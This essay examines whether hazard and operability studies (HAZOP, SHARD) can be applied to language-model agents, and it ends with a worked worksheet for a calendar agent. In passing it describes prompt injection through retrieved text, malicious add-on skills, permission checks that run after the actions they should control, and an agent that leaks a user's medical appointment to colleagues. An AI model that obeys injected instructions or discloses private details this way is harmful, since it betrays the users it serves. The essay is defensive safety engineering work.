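# Language-model agents as HAZOP nodes: what analysing prompts, tool calls, memory and outputs can and cannot find

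## What HAZOP needs and what a language-model agent is made of

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a team review of an engineering design. The team goes through the design piece by piece and asks how each piece could depart from what its designers meant it to do, what might cause that, and what harm could follow. The method began at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries in 1963, when three people met three days a week for four months to review the plans for a new phenol plant. It has since become standard practice worldwide, according to *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024), guidance from the IChemE Safety Centre, part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers. Engineers now also use it on train controls, operating procedures and software.

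A newer proposal would extend HAZOP to language-model agents. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. An agent connects such a model to other software, so that the model's output can trigger actions such as searching a file store, changing a database or sending an email. Whether HAZOP suits these agents depends on the method's assumptions, which are easiest to see in a chemical plant.

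### One line in a kerosene plant

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) include a worked example of an invented refinery that recovers clean kerosene from dirty solvent returned by engine repairers. A pipe labelled L0 feeds the dirty kerosene into a distillation column. Next to the column, a pump circulates hot oil in a closed loop between a gas furnace and the reboiler, a heat exchanger that boils the kerosene.

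The study team has five members, including the design engineer, an instrument engineer and a maintenance supervisor, and an outside consultant chairs it. They work from the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the plant's lines, valves and instruments. First they choose a section of the diagram to study, called a node, which here is L0. The designer then states the node's design intent, which is for L0 to carry kerosene to the column at a preset rate held by a control valve. Next the chair takes the team through a list of guidewords, such as "high", "low" and "reverse". Combining "high" with "flow" gives a deviation, a specific departure from the intent. For each deviation, the team looks for a credible cause, works out the consequence, and checks whether a safeguard already exists. The secretary records the answers in a table called the worksheet. Four of its rows are shown below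 in shortened form.

| Node | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed line L0 | High flow | Flow controller fault | Liquid rises in the column and floods the reboiler's outlet line; the column stops working | None recorded | Independent high-flow alarm |
| Feed line L0 | Low flow | Failed feed pump or jammed valve | The column runs hotter, which the reboiler can handle | None recorded | None |
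| Hot-oil loop | Low flow | Circulation pump fails | The reboiler loses heat; the temperature controller opens the gas valve further and the furnace overheats | None recorded | Flow sensor that shuts off the furnace |
| Hot-oil loop | Contamination | Water from the air enters through a vent | Water turns to steam and explodes | None recorded | Steam vents, nitrogen in the vent, no dead ends in the pipework |

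The two hot-oil rows show why the procedure is worth its tedium. When the circulation pump fails, the temperature controller overheats the furnace while working as designed, so a check of the controller alone would find no fault. In the contamination row, the vent belongs to a surge tank that the team had just recommended to take up the oil's expansion as it heats, so the team found a hazard in its own recommendation.

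Guidewords vary with the industry. The international standard for the method, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives seven basic ones: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, and other than. It adds early, late, before and after for systems in which timing or order matters. SHARD, a HAZOP variant from the 1990s, adapts the guidewords to data flows in software.

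### What the method takes for granted

The standard defines design intent as the designer's desired or specified range of behaviour, and it has the team divide the system so that each part's intent "can be adequately defined". It also makes an accurate and complete representation of the design a prerequisite. HAZOP therefore assumes that the designers have drawn the system, know what each part is for, and can state how it should behave. Without a stated intent, "high flow" has no meaning because there is no intended flow to compare it with.

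In the written description of the kerosene example, the kerosene flows to the column by gravity, but the worksheet lists a failed feed pump as a cause of low flow. This inconsistency is harmless in an illustration, but a real team would have to settle which was right before relying on that row. The need for detail also limits when a study can take place. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that a project at the concept stage does not yet have enough data for a HAZOP, and the New South Wales Department of Planning places the study at final design, before construction begins.

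The department's guide claims that guidewords will lead a team to explore every conceivable way in which operation could deviate from the intention. IEC's claim is more careful and is the better one to rely on. It holds only if the properties under study cover all aspects of the design intent and the guidewords cover all possible deviations. A pipe has a handful of properties, such as flow, pressure, temperature and composition, so a team can be fairly confident of having listed them all. It is much less obvious what the complete list would be for a paragraph of English.

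Regulators care about how a team looked for hazards as well as what it found. In New South Wales a company may have to submit its HAZOP report to the authority that approves the plant, and the report must list the deviations on which the team decided to take no action as well as those it acted on. The same concern applies to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine the safety cases that AI researchers have begun to write for the most capable models. They point out that safety management begins with scoping the system and identifying its hazards, and that for frontier AI it is still unclear which hazardous events to include. A reviewer told that every identified hazard is under control can therefore ask how the team looked for hazards. A HAZOP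 worksheet partly answers this, because it records which nodes the team examined, which guidewords it used and what it dismissed, but it can't show what the team failed to imagine.

### The agent as a loop

Suppose a user asks an office assistant, built on a language model, to find last month's invoice from a supplier and email it to the accountant. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read before producing its next output. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. The model's first output is a tool call, a structured request that names the file-search tool and the words to search for. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model then uses this longer context to produce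 a second tool call, with the accountant's address and the file to attach. The scaffold sends the email and adds a confirmation to the context. The model writes a closing message to the user, and the loop ends.

In this example, the model only produced text, and the scaffold did the searching and sending. *SafeHarness* (2026), a design for securing agents, describes the loop formally. At step $k$ the scaffold presents a context $c_k$ to the model $M$ and receives a response $r_k = M(c_k)$. If $r_k$ contains a tool call, the scaffold executes it and works the result into the next context, $c_{k+1}$. Errors can therefore carry over between steps. If the search returns the wrong supplier's invoice, that invoice becomes part of the next context. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that tool results typically re-enter the context with no explicit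 mark of how far to trust them, and that some tool actions are irreversible. In this example, the email cannot be recalled once the accountant has it.

Some of the loop's rules exist only as text in the context. For example, a prompt in *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for risks from agents' stored memories, instructs the model to call one tool at a time and wait for the result before continuing. A scaffold could enforce that rule in code by blocking a second call while the first is running. A prompt only requests this behaviour, so engineers have to test whether the model's output conforms. Both versions express the same design intent, but only the code version has an enforcement mechanism that an engineer can inspect.

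Programmers wrote the agent's scaffold, so they can open the file that builds the context, point to the lines that insert the stored notes, and explain what those lines are for. An analyst could draw the scaffold much as a process engineer draws a plant. For the model, developers chose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then set the numerical weights. Nobody assigned a job to any weight, so no drawing shows the model's inner parts with an intended function beside each.

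The missing drawing matters more because the model has a major role. In older automated systems, the planner was often a finite-state machine, a program whose author lists every state it can be in and every permitted move between them. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with current agents, where the order of operations emerges from the text the model generates as it runs. An analyst can list the tools the office assistant can call, but no diagram shows the order in which it will call them or the arguments it will use.

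Plants also contain equipment whose inner workings the HAZOP team may know little about, such as a compressor that a contractor delivers with its control system as a finished package. But the contractor has drawings, and the team can ask for them or bring in the person who made them. A language model's developer could not give the team an equivalent account of the model's inner workings, even if they were in the room and eager to help.

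### The proposal

The proposal is to apply HAZOP to the parts of an agent that do have a design. Prompts, retrieved text, tool calls and their results, writes to memory, and final outputs all pass through the scaffold, and an analyst can treat them as the nodes and flows of the study, with text or structured data as the flows. The model itself is a single opaque node. The analyst can see its inputs and outputs but has no design that records the causes of what happens between them. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) comes close to this proposal by including HAZOP in a catalogue of risk-management strategies for systems built on language models. Most papers that mention HAZOP and language models together are about using a model to carry out a HAZOP on a plant. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had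 four models write worksheets from a piping diagram, and in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on a portable water production system.

There are decent reasons to expect HAZOP to transfer to language-model agents. IEC counts data and software among the materials a study can follow, and it lists communication, interfaces and data processing as likely characteristics of each part in a computer-based system. An agent's flows are also easy to record. *AutoSpec* (2026), which derives safety rules for agents from examples, represents each session as a trace of states, actions and observations and labels it safe or unsafe. For example, a session that only reads files is safe, but one that deletes a user's directory of login keys is unsafe. HAZOP also starts from deviations, so a team can ask what would follow if an email went to the wrong address without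 first knowing how the model would come to write that address. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the ways each component can break, and no one has a list of those for a language model.

*ARGOS* (2026), a method for deriving safety requirements for robots, objects that automated hazard analysis assumes a finite, predefined list of functions, such as "navigate" or "lift", and that this assumption fails once users can give a robot open-ended instructions in ordinary language. The same holds for the office assistant, whose users may ask for almost anything. Studying interfaces avoids part of this problem, because the assistant can act on the world only through the tools that its scaffold offers, and a team can examine those one at a time. But the interfaces do not limit the content that passes through them. A correctly formed call to the email tool may send any message to any address,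 and whether that message is a deviation depends on what the user intended, which they may have expressed earlier and only vaguely.

The worksheet's column for causes is harder to fill in. If the assistant sends the wrong invoice because the search tool returned an outdated file, the team can name the cause and propose a safeguard there. If the search returned the right file, the instructions were clear, and the model attached a different document anyway, the hazard is model-originated, meaning it arises from what the model does with correct inputs. The team can still record the wrong attachment as a deviation of the tool call, but they could write little more under "cause" than that the model produced it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) instead uses a method that starts from the ways a controller's actions could be unsafe. For HAZOP, the question is how many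 of an agent's hazards a team can find by studying its interfaces, and whether hazards that start inside the model show up there in a form the team could foresee and guard against.

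## Drawing an agent as nodes and flows

A plant's designers give the HAZOP team a drawing. An agent may come with only source code, so the analyst has to draw it before the study can start. Security engineers already have a notation for this, the data flow diagram. In its simplest form it has four kinds of element: external entities such as users, processes that act on data, stores that hold data, and the flows between them. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, drew one for a small company's system that uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. With 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities, the diagram is small enough that a team could reasonably go through it flow by flow. Even with a diagram this small, the paper counts three components that use a language model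 but then analyses four.

### From scaffold to diagram

The same notation works for the office assistant. Suppose it has three tools: file search, an address book and email. The table below sorts its components into active parts, stores and flows, and shows where a HAZOP team would look for each one's design intent.

| Item | Role in the diagram | Where to find its design intent |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Active part (the opaque node) | The developer's instructions say what it should do; no design says how |
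| File search (a retriever, which picks documents for the model to read), address book, email | Active parts | Each tool's code and documentation |
| Context builder | Active part | The scaffold's code |
| Company files, notes from earlier sessions | Stores | Rules on what the agent may save, and for how long |
| Standing instructions, user's request, tool descriptions | Flows into the model | The words of the developer, the user and each tool's author |
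| Tool calls | Flows from the model to the tools | A schema for the form; the user's request for the content |
| Tool results | Flows from the tools into the context | Each tool's code and documentation |
| Memory writes | Flows into the notes | The scaffold's code, or an instruction in the prompt |

A tool call has two design intents, one for its form and one for its content. The scaffold can check the form automatically against the schema, a declared format for the call's fields, but that check can't show whether the email is going to the right accountant.

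The context combines several flows into one long text before the model reads it, so an analyst who draws a single arrow labelled "prompt" loses track of who wrote which part. It is better to draw the developer's instructions, the user's request and the search results as separate arrows up to the context builder, because each has a different author and can go wrong for different reasons. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, similarly recommends that the software itself insert retrieved text into prompts through labelled slots for title, snippet and citation.

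The analyst can avoid missing arrows by following the agent's loop through the code. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a generic loop in which the scaffold checks each proposed step against a set of policies before it runs a tool, then writes the call and its result to memory. The policy check therefore needs its own box between the model and the tools. Memory needs an arrow in each direction, because the agent writes to it after every call and reads from it whenever it builds a new context.

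### Published lists of parts

Several groups have published lists of an agent's parts, and the lists differ because they serve different purposes. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, wrote theirs for organisations that have to approve many agents. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, looked for security flaws in the source code of agents that run on a user's own computer. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, needed places to insert attacks and observe their effects. Nowaczyk was explaining how to build a reliable agent.

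| Source | Parts |
|---|---|
| Khoo and colleagues | Model, tools, instructions, memory |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Models, tools, retrieval, humans, memory |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prompt builder, parser, tool dispatcher, skill loader, memory writer, network client, permission gate |
| Nowaczyk | Goal manager, planner, tool router, executor, memory, verifiers, safety monitor, telemetry |

Tools and memory appear in some form on all four lists, but the model does not. Zhang and colleagues leave it out because they were auditing the code around it, and Nowaczyk places it inside the planner, which he says is often a generative model. Khoo and colleagues count instructions as a component, but a HAZOP would treat them as a flow because they are text that passes into the model. Only Ghosh and colleagues list humans. A HAZOP of the office assistant should include them too, because the user supplies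 much of the design intent.

Nowaczyk's list describes a well-built agent, and many real agents lack some of the parts on it. Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, compared 70 publicly available agent projects and found that moderate isolation of the agent's actions was common but high-assurance auditing was rare. A team should draw the parts it finds in the code and use the published lists to identify what might be missing. If there is no verifier between the model and the email tool, the diagram should show an arrow directly from the model to the tool.

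### How large a node should be

*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), which adapts HAZOP to diagrams of software, warns that a study's results are questionable when its boundary is too broad, and that the number of combinations explodes when analysts go into too much detail.

A coarse diagram can hide failures. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model refuses a dangerous request, but the parser, which turns the model's text into something the scaffold can act on, strips the refusal out. If the team has drawn the scaffold as one box, this failure happens inside the box, where no guideword applies to it. If the parser is a separate node, the team can apply "part of" to the flow between the parser and the tool dispatcher, and ask what happens when only part of the model's message gets through.

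A tool can also be too large to serve as one node. Khoo and colleagues point out that a single connection to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code. They also note that several competing search tools do much the same job, and conclude that an organisation should analyse capabilities instead of individual tools. In a HAZOP, it makes sense to split the GitHub connection by action, because a team can state the intent of "commit code" but not of "GitHub connection". Merging the search tools is riskier, because two tools with the same purpose can return different results and fail in different ways. The hardest case is a tool that runs shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, because a single box on the diagram then covers almost anything the user's account allows.

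Security analysts often divide a system at its trust boundaries, where data passes between parts with different privileges. In their diagram of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's machine, Zhang and colleagues found three that mattered most: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core calls tools, and where the agent connects to the network. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) defines eight boundaries for a healthcare system and treats flows that stay inside a boundary as secure. This saves work when the concern is attackers, but a HAZOP must examine those internal flows too, because an outdated invoice from the company's own trusted file store can cause a wrong payment with no attacker involved.

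A reasonable rule is to draw a separate node wherever the team can state an intent that differs from the intents of neighbouring nodes and could check in the logs whether the agent met it. Teams will still disagree about node boundaries, as they do when analysing plants.

### The declared, permitted and recorded graphs

An agent's tools and the transitions between them can form three different graphs. The declared graph is the order of work the designers intended. For the office assistant, this might be searching for the invoice, then looking up the accountant, then sending the email, which gives two transitions. The permitted graph contains every transition that the scaffold's code will carry out. If the scaffold offers all three tools at every step, there are nine, including sending an email before looking up the address and sending two emails in a row. The recorded graph contains the transitions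 that appear in traces, the logs of past runs.

*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes programming frameworks in which the developer connects agents, tools and human approval steps in a fixed graph that the software must follow. Other programs can extract this graph from the code and check it before anyone runs the agent. *Agentproof* (2026) presents one such checker and gives an example in which a request passes through a classifier, a router and a handler to a step that drafts a response, then gets stuck because no edge leads out of that step. The checker finds this dead end without predicting what any model will write.

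When the model chooses the next call, it may not follow the declared graph, so a HAZOP should take its flows from the permitted graph and its design intent from the declared one. For the office assistant, the scaffold permits seven transitions that the designers did not plan, and the HAZOP team can discuss these as deviations. Some are harmless, such as a second search after a poor first one.

Finding the permitted graph takes some work, because it depends on what the code does, which may differ from what its developers believe it does. *AgentFlow* (2026) recovers the dependencies between models, prompts, tools and memory from source code, and across 5,399 real agent programs it found 238 risky routes from prompts to tools. But automated analysis misses some flaws. Zhang and colleagues tested their detection rules on 217 published security flaws in OpenClaw that they had not used to write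 the rules. With these rules, one scanning tool caught 66.8% of the flaws and another caught 75.1%. They also discuss permission checks that run only after the action they should control, which an analyst reading the code could wrongly draw as closed gates.

Traces record what an agent has done so far. Ghosh and colleagues published 10,796 of them from a research assistant that searches documents and writes reports. They chose this assistant partly because it avoids the complications of an agent that picks its own tools. It carries out its steps in a predetermined order and repeats its loops a set number of times, so its three graphs should be nearly identical. If an agent does pick its own tools, even a large set of traces can't show that an unseen route is impossible. Traces also record which call followed which result, but not whether the result influenced the call, because that influence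 passes through the model.

### Counting sequences and pairs

If the model chooses each call from $k$ tools, the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the length of the run, reaching $k^L$ for $L$ calls. Three tools and ten calls give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences. If the agent may stop after any number of calls from one to ten, the total is 88,572. These figures count only the order of the tools, so emails to different people count as the same call. They also assume a limit on the number of calls, which some agents may not have. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), earlier code-analysis methods did not check whether an agent could repeat costly or state-changing actions without an effective limit.

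No team could review 59,049 sequences, but it can review each pair of a source and a call, because each tool's result enters the shared context, where it can influence any later call. For example, the team can ask whether a bad result from the address book could lead to a bad email. With $k$ tools there are $k^2$ pairs, which is 9 for three tools and 900 for thirty. These include each tool's effect on its own later use, as when one search result changes the next search. The user's request, the standing instructions and the stored notes are also sources, and they would add nine pairs to the three-tool case.

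The diagram is smaller still, because every call leaves the model and every result returns to the context. An agent with $k$ tools needs only $k$ call flows and $k$ result flows, or 60 flows for 30 tools. The team applies the guidewords to these flows, and considers the 900 pairs when it fills in the consequences column and asks where a bad result could lead. With IEC's 11 guidewords and one property per flow, 60 flows yield 660 combinations. That would be a long study, though many of the combinations would be meaningless and quick to dismiss.

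A list of pairs is shorter, but it leaves out hazards that arise only from two results together. Suppose the file search returns a confidential contract alongside the invoice, and the address book returns an outside accountant with the same name as the company's own. Either result might be harmless alone, but together they could lead the agent to send the contract outside the company. A careful team might notice this while discussing one of the pairs, but the list would not lead them to it.

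The scaffold's design can also reduce the number of routes. Nowaczyk contrasts two patterns, ReAct and ReWOO. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, so each result can change what it does next. In ReWOO, the model writes a complete plan, with placeholders for the results, before the scaffold runs any tools. A search result in ReWOO can still put the wrong address into an email, but it can't add an email that was not in the plan. The plan also serves as a declared graph for that one task, and a supervisor can check it before any tool runs.

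### Tools and sub-agents that arrive at run time

An agent can gain a new tool during a HAZOP study, whereas a plant's pipework stays the same. Most of the projects Hu studied keep their tools in a registry, a list that the scaffold reads. Hu also found a newer trend towards plug-ins and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for declaring tools to agents and calling them. Adding a fourth tool to the office assistant raises the number of pairs from 9 to 16 and the number of ten-call sequences from 59,049 to 1,048,576. Even before the model calls the new tool, the tool's description enters the context and may change which of the old tools the model picks.

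Loading a tool is itself a hazard. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of more than 300 malicious skills (add-ons for agents) on download sites such as ClawHub. They also describe how a scaffold could run a harmless skill's setup code before the permission check. If an agent can load skills, its diagram needs the download site as an external entity and the skill loader as a node. The team can then study "add a tool" as an operation with its own deviations, such as a tool whose description does not match its behaviour. The team must still revisit the worksheet whenever the registry changes, or have the scaffold refuse any tool that the study did not cover.

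Sub-agents are harder to draw. A sub-agent is a second model that does part of the first model's task, with its own context, tools and opaque node. The arrangement of agents affects how errors spread. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, notes that in a line of agents a tainted input can pass from each agent to the next, whereas a central coordinator can confine a failure to one sub-agent but exposes all of them to its own mistakes. When an agent creates sub-agents as it runs, the number of boxes to draw isn't known in advance, so the practical approach is to study one standard sub-agent with a fixed maximum set of tools and a fixed format for its reports.

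### Whether a scaffold has enough design intent

Nowaczyk makes the best case for studying scaffolds, although he never mentions HAZOP. He argues that "reliability is, first and foremost, an architectural property" that depends on how developers divide a system into components, what the interfaces allow, and which checks surround the parts that reason and act. His example is an agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of self-driving service vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, the planner suggests a cause and a series of tool calls. A verifier compares the proposed cause and calls with known failure modes and company policy. A gateway checks the parameters and runs a simulation, and a supervisor may then authorise a reversible reduction in the vehicle's power. If any check fails, the agent takes no action and alerts a human.

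If he is right, a HAZOP of the interfaces would cover the places where developers can do most to prevent harm. But his chapter is a design argument and does not measure how much good architecture reduces an agent's unreliability. The argument's weakest point shows in his own example, where the verifier can reject a diagnosis that contradicts known failure modes but would pass a plausible wrong one, along with the tool calls that follow from it. Some of the checks may also be language models, since he recommends combining a model's critique with fixed rules, and each such model adds another opaque node to the diagram.

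Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered HAZOP but did not use it because it assumes "well-defined process nodes with clear design intent rather than adversarial dynamics". They used STPA and two related methods instead to analyse an AI company's internal use of coding agents. That system is much larger than one scaffold, since it includes the monitoring, the company's policies and the staff who review the code.

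The part of the objection about nodes is mostly answered for a single scaffold, because programmers wrote the components and software can recover much of the diagram from the code. The exceptions are the model, general-purpose tools such as the shell, and anything that arrives at run time.

A team can state the exact design intent of a permission gate or memory writer, but not of the order of the calls or the content of an email. The objection about design intent therefore still holds for the flows that carry the most risk. Rules enforced in code would partly solve this. For example, if the scaffold blocked emails to any address not in the address book, the team would have a definite intent to test.

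HAZOP also has no step for an attacker who, unlike a failed pump, looks for the weakest point in a system and tries again after engineers add a safeguard. A team can still list a malicious document as a cause, and applying "other than" to retrieved text should lead it to ask what happens if a search result contains instructions. To analyse an attacker who adapts, the team would need to add a security method that uses the same diagram. One candidate is STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, including tampering and information disclosure.

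Carlucci and colleagues also wanted methods that find hazards arising from interactions between parts that have not failed. They don't say that HAZOP misses these, and the overheated furnace in the kerosene plant suggests it can find some. Overall, their objection is strong for a whole company, where nobody has written down the intended flow of a code reviewer's attention, but weaker for one agent with a fixed set of narrow tools.

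### How far anyone has taken the proposal

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a complete HAZOP of a language-model agent, from a list of nodes to a finished worksheet. Five searches, three of a preprint archive and two of the wider web, found none. A company may have done one privately, or a published study may use another name for the method, since several groups now extract graphs from agents' code and analyse them for safety. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* recommends HAZOP but does not carry one out.

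The closest existing methods each differ in some way from a HAZOP of a language-model agent. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes a HAZOP-like method that uses nodes and the data or control flows between them, but it is for systems with learned components in general. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI, but none of its three case studies involves an agent. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) is closer in form. Chambers, who works at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, filled in part of a HAZOP worksheet for a self-driving factory vehicle, using new guidewords such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". In one row, the vehicle is overconfident about clearing an obstacle and hits a person or a piece of equipment. Chambers describes the vehicle's steering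 and speed decisions as coming from a "black box", yet his nodes include path planning and a decision-making unit, which seem to lie inside that box. The vehicle also has no prompts, tool calls or notes.

The most useful evidence on how such a study might go comes from Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, who applied three published threat-analysis methods to the processes that use language models in a diagram of a working system. They compared the results with a standard list of ten risks for language-model applications. Two of the methods flagged prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, at all four processes. None of the three identified excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than is safe without human checks. The study covered only one system, and the researchers left a risk unmarked when the match was unclear. A HAZOP might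 have done better, because it starts from what each flow is for, whereas these methods work from catalogues of attacks, but someone would have to apply the guidewords to a real agent to find out.

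## Applying guidewords to an agent's interfaces: a worked example

SHARD, the software variant of HAZOP, is the closest precedent for a HAZOP of an agent because its analysts study data flows instead of pipes. *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, Pumfrey's 1999 doctoral thesis at the University of York, set out the method after a series of trials, mostly with British Aerospace companies. Engineers still use it. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays.

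### SHARD's guidewords

Pumfrey treats each transmission of information as a service, meaning the delivery of a particular value at a particular time. He adds "commission" to an existing classification of computer failures, which gives six classes.

| What goes wrong | Failure class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Omission | No message arrives |
| Provision | Commission | A message arrives when there should be none |
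| Timing | Early | The message arrives too soon, by the clock or relative to other events |
| Timing | Late | The message arrives too late, by the clock or relative to other events |
| Value | Coarse wrong value | The content is wrong and the recipient can detect it |
| Value | Subtle wrong value | The content is wrong and the recipient cannot detect it |

At first he refined these classes into a customised table of guidewords for each combination of data type and communication protocol. In the second trial the team kept arguing over the table's wording and had to revisit finished pages whenever it changed. In the end they said they would rather have used the six plain classes. They also had trouble with the two value classes, because it was unclear whether "detectable" meant that someone could in principle build a detector or that the design already contained one. The third trial showed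 that detectability doesn't apply only to values, since an omission or a delay can also go unnoticed.

The final method therefore has five guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and value. Analysts ask separately whether each deviation can be detected. The example below keeps the six earlier classes because the line between coarse and subtle errors is hard to draw in text, but every row also covers detection, as in the final method.

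### The steps and the trials

The final method has ten steps.

1. Understand the design, including how the system starts, stops and recovers from errors.
2. Choose a flow, beginning with the system's outputs and working back to its inputs.
3. Describe the flow and its intended behaviour.
4. Check that the intended behaviour is itself safe.
5. Use a guideword to suggest a deviation.
6. Look for plausible causes, including faults inside whatever produced the flow.
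7. Work out the effects.
8. Note whether anything could detect the deviation, and whether the design already does.
9. Accept the design, with a reason, or recommend a change.
10. Summarise the findings.

The analysts repeat steps 5 to 9 for each guideword, then return to step 2 for the next flow. If a guideword makes no sense for a flow, they write "N/A" in the worksheet to show that they considered it. Step 4 is there because a specification can be wrong. A flow that meets its specification may still be dangerous, and no guideword would reveal this because guidewords only produce departures from the specification.

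Pumfrey starts from the outputs because a computer can contribute to harm only through them. If an output has no hazardous deviations, the flows that feed only that output need little further study. This saves less work when analysing an agent, because every tool result enters the shared context and so almost no flow feeds only one output.

The largest team trial covered an aircraft subsystem that ran tests and collected maintenance data. In two days, which included a practice example, five people finished only seven flows, three of them so similar that the team could have treated them as one. The team spent much of the time explaining the design notation and discussing questions that nobody in the room could answer. Even so, they confirmed a suspected hazard that the earlier hazard analysis had not described. They also found every safety-related failure that the earlier analyses had listed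 for the same functions. However, the sample was small, and the comparison was not independent because some of the team had helped to write those analyses.

In another trial, Pumfrey and a colleague analysed a computer-assisted braking system. They recorded 73 deviations on nine main flows and spent about 300 hours, though they had to redo much of the work at least twice because the design kept changing. Two people working together got more done per hour than one person alone. In a third trial, an engineer from British Aerospace Airbus applied SHARD to a partly finished design and found a problem that the project team had discovered only when they tested the equipment on a rig. The analysis cost less than a twenty-fifth of the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey warns that this one discovery distorts the figure and says SHARD usually costs about as much as other methods.

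The trials provide reasonable evidence that a few guidewords can expose real problems in data flows, but no evidence about free text. Pumfrey's analysts found out what values a flow could take by looking up its data type in the design documents.

### The calendar agent and its nine flows

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an agent small enough to analyse in this way. It resolves scheduling conflicts after a user edits a calendar, and it has three tools. `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends an email to an address. They chose an agent with a single job because they considered it hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. A HAZOP needs a narrow agent for the same reason.

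In their illustration, a user adds an event called "STD treatment appointment" from noon to 1 PM the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to 3 PM, and the user agrees. Although there is no attacker and every tool works correctly, the agent then sends colleagues a notification email that reveals the appointment.

Doshi and colleagues wrote two requirements for the agent and then a stricter specification for each. They derived the requirements using STPA rather than guidewords, by listing what users and attendees value and asking how the agent could damage it.

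| Subject | Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Content of emails | REQ1: include only essential event details, which are time, location, title and description; leave out private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it | SPEC1: an event's details are private to anyone not attending it, and so is information derived from them; an email must exclude whatever is private to its recipient |
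| Notification | REQ2: when the agent updates an event, promptly notify all other attendees | SPEC2: follow each `update_event` call directly with one email to every attendee |

The agent has nine flows. Two go into the model at the start, one carrying the standing instructions and tool descriptions and the other carrying the user's edit. Each of the three tools adds a call and a result, and the ninth flow is the final message to the user. The agent's question about 3 PM counts as an extra message on the final-message flow, and the user's answer as an extra message on the edit flow, because each has the same sender and recipient as that flow.

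Nine flows and six guidewords give 54 cells. The braking study had the same dimensions and found 73 deviations, so one cell can hold several. Other cells are empty or harmless. In the three robot projects reported in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, analysts considered between 676 and 2,196 deviations in the messages between people and robots. They found a meaningful interpretation for 42% of them in one project, 24% in another and 4% in the last. Two people who know the scaffold can therefore complete the calendar agent's worksheet in a few days at most.

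### Ten of the 54 cells

The worksheet below covers ten cells, one of which takes two rows. The last column shows whether the design intent is checkable, meaning a program could compare the agent's logs with a written rule and get a definite answer.

| Flow | Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Is the intent checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` call | Omission | The agent moves the meeting but does not email Bob | The model ends the loop too soon | Bob turns up at noon | Yes, by comparing emails sent with the attendee list |
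| `send_email` call | Early | The email goes out before the calendar changes | The model calls the tools in the wrong order | If the change then fails, Bob has the wrong time | Yes, from the order of calls |
| `send_email` call | Coarse wrong value | The address field contains only "Bob" | The model produces a malformed call | The tool rejects the call and Bob hears nothing | Yes, with the schema |
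| `send_email` call | Subtle wrong value (recipient) | The email goes to a different Bob | Two contacts share a name | An outsider learns of the meeting and the right Bob does not hear of the change | Yes, with the attendee list |
| `send_email` call | Subtle wrong value (body) | The email gives the medical appointment as the reason for the change | The model adds an explanation from the context | Colleagues learn private health information | Only in part: a search finds the exact title but not a paraphrase |
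| `update_event` call | Commission | The agent moves a meeting that the user wanted to keep | Nothing in the context shows that the meeting matters | The user misses an important meeting | Only if the design states which moves need approval |
| `update_event` call | Subtle wrong value | The meeting moves to 3 AM | The model confuses 12-hour and 24-hour times | Nobody attends | Yes for working hours and clashes; no for whether the new time is the best one |
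| `update_event` result | Late | Confirmation arrives after the scaffold has stopped waiting | The calendar service is slow | The agent reports a failure that did not happen | Yes, once someone sets a time limit |
| `list_events` result | Omission | The list leaves out an event at 3 PM | The tool returns only the first page of events | The agent creates a new clash | Yes, if the tool also reports the total number of events |
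| `list_events` result | Early | N/A: a result cannot arrive before its call | | | |
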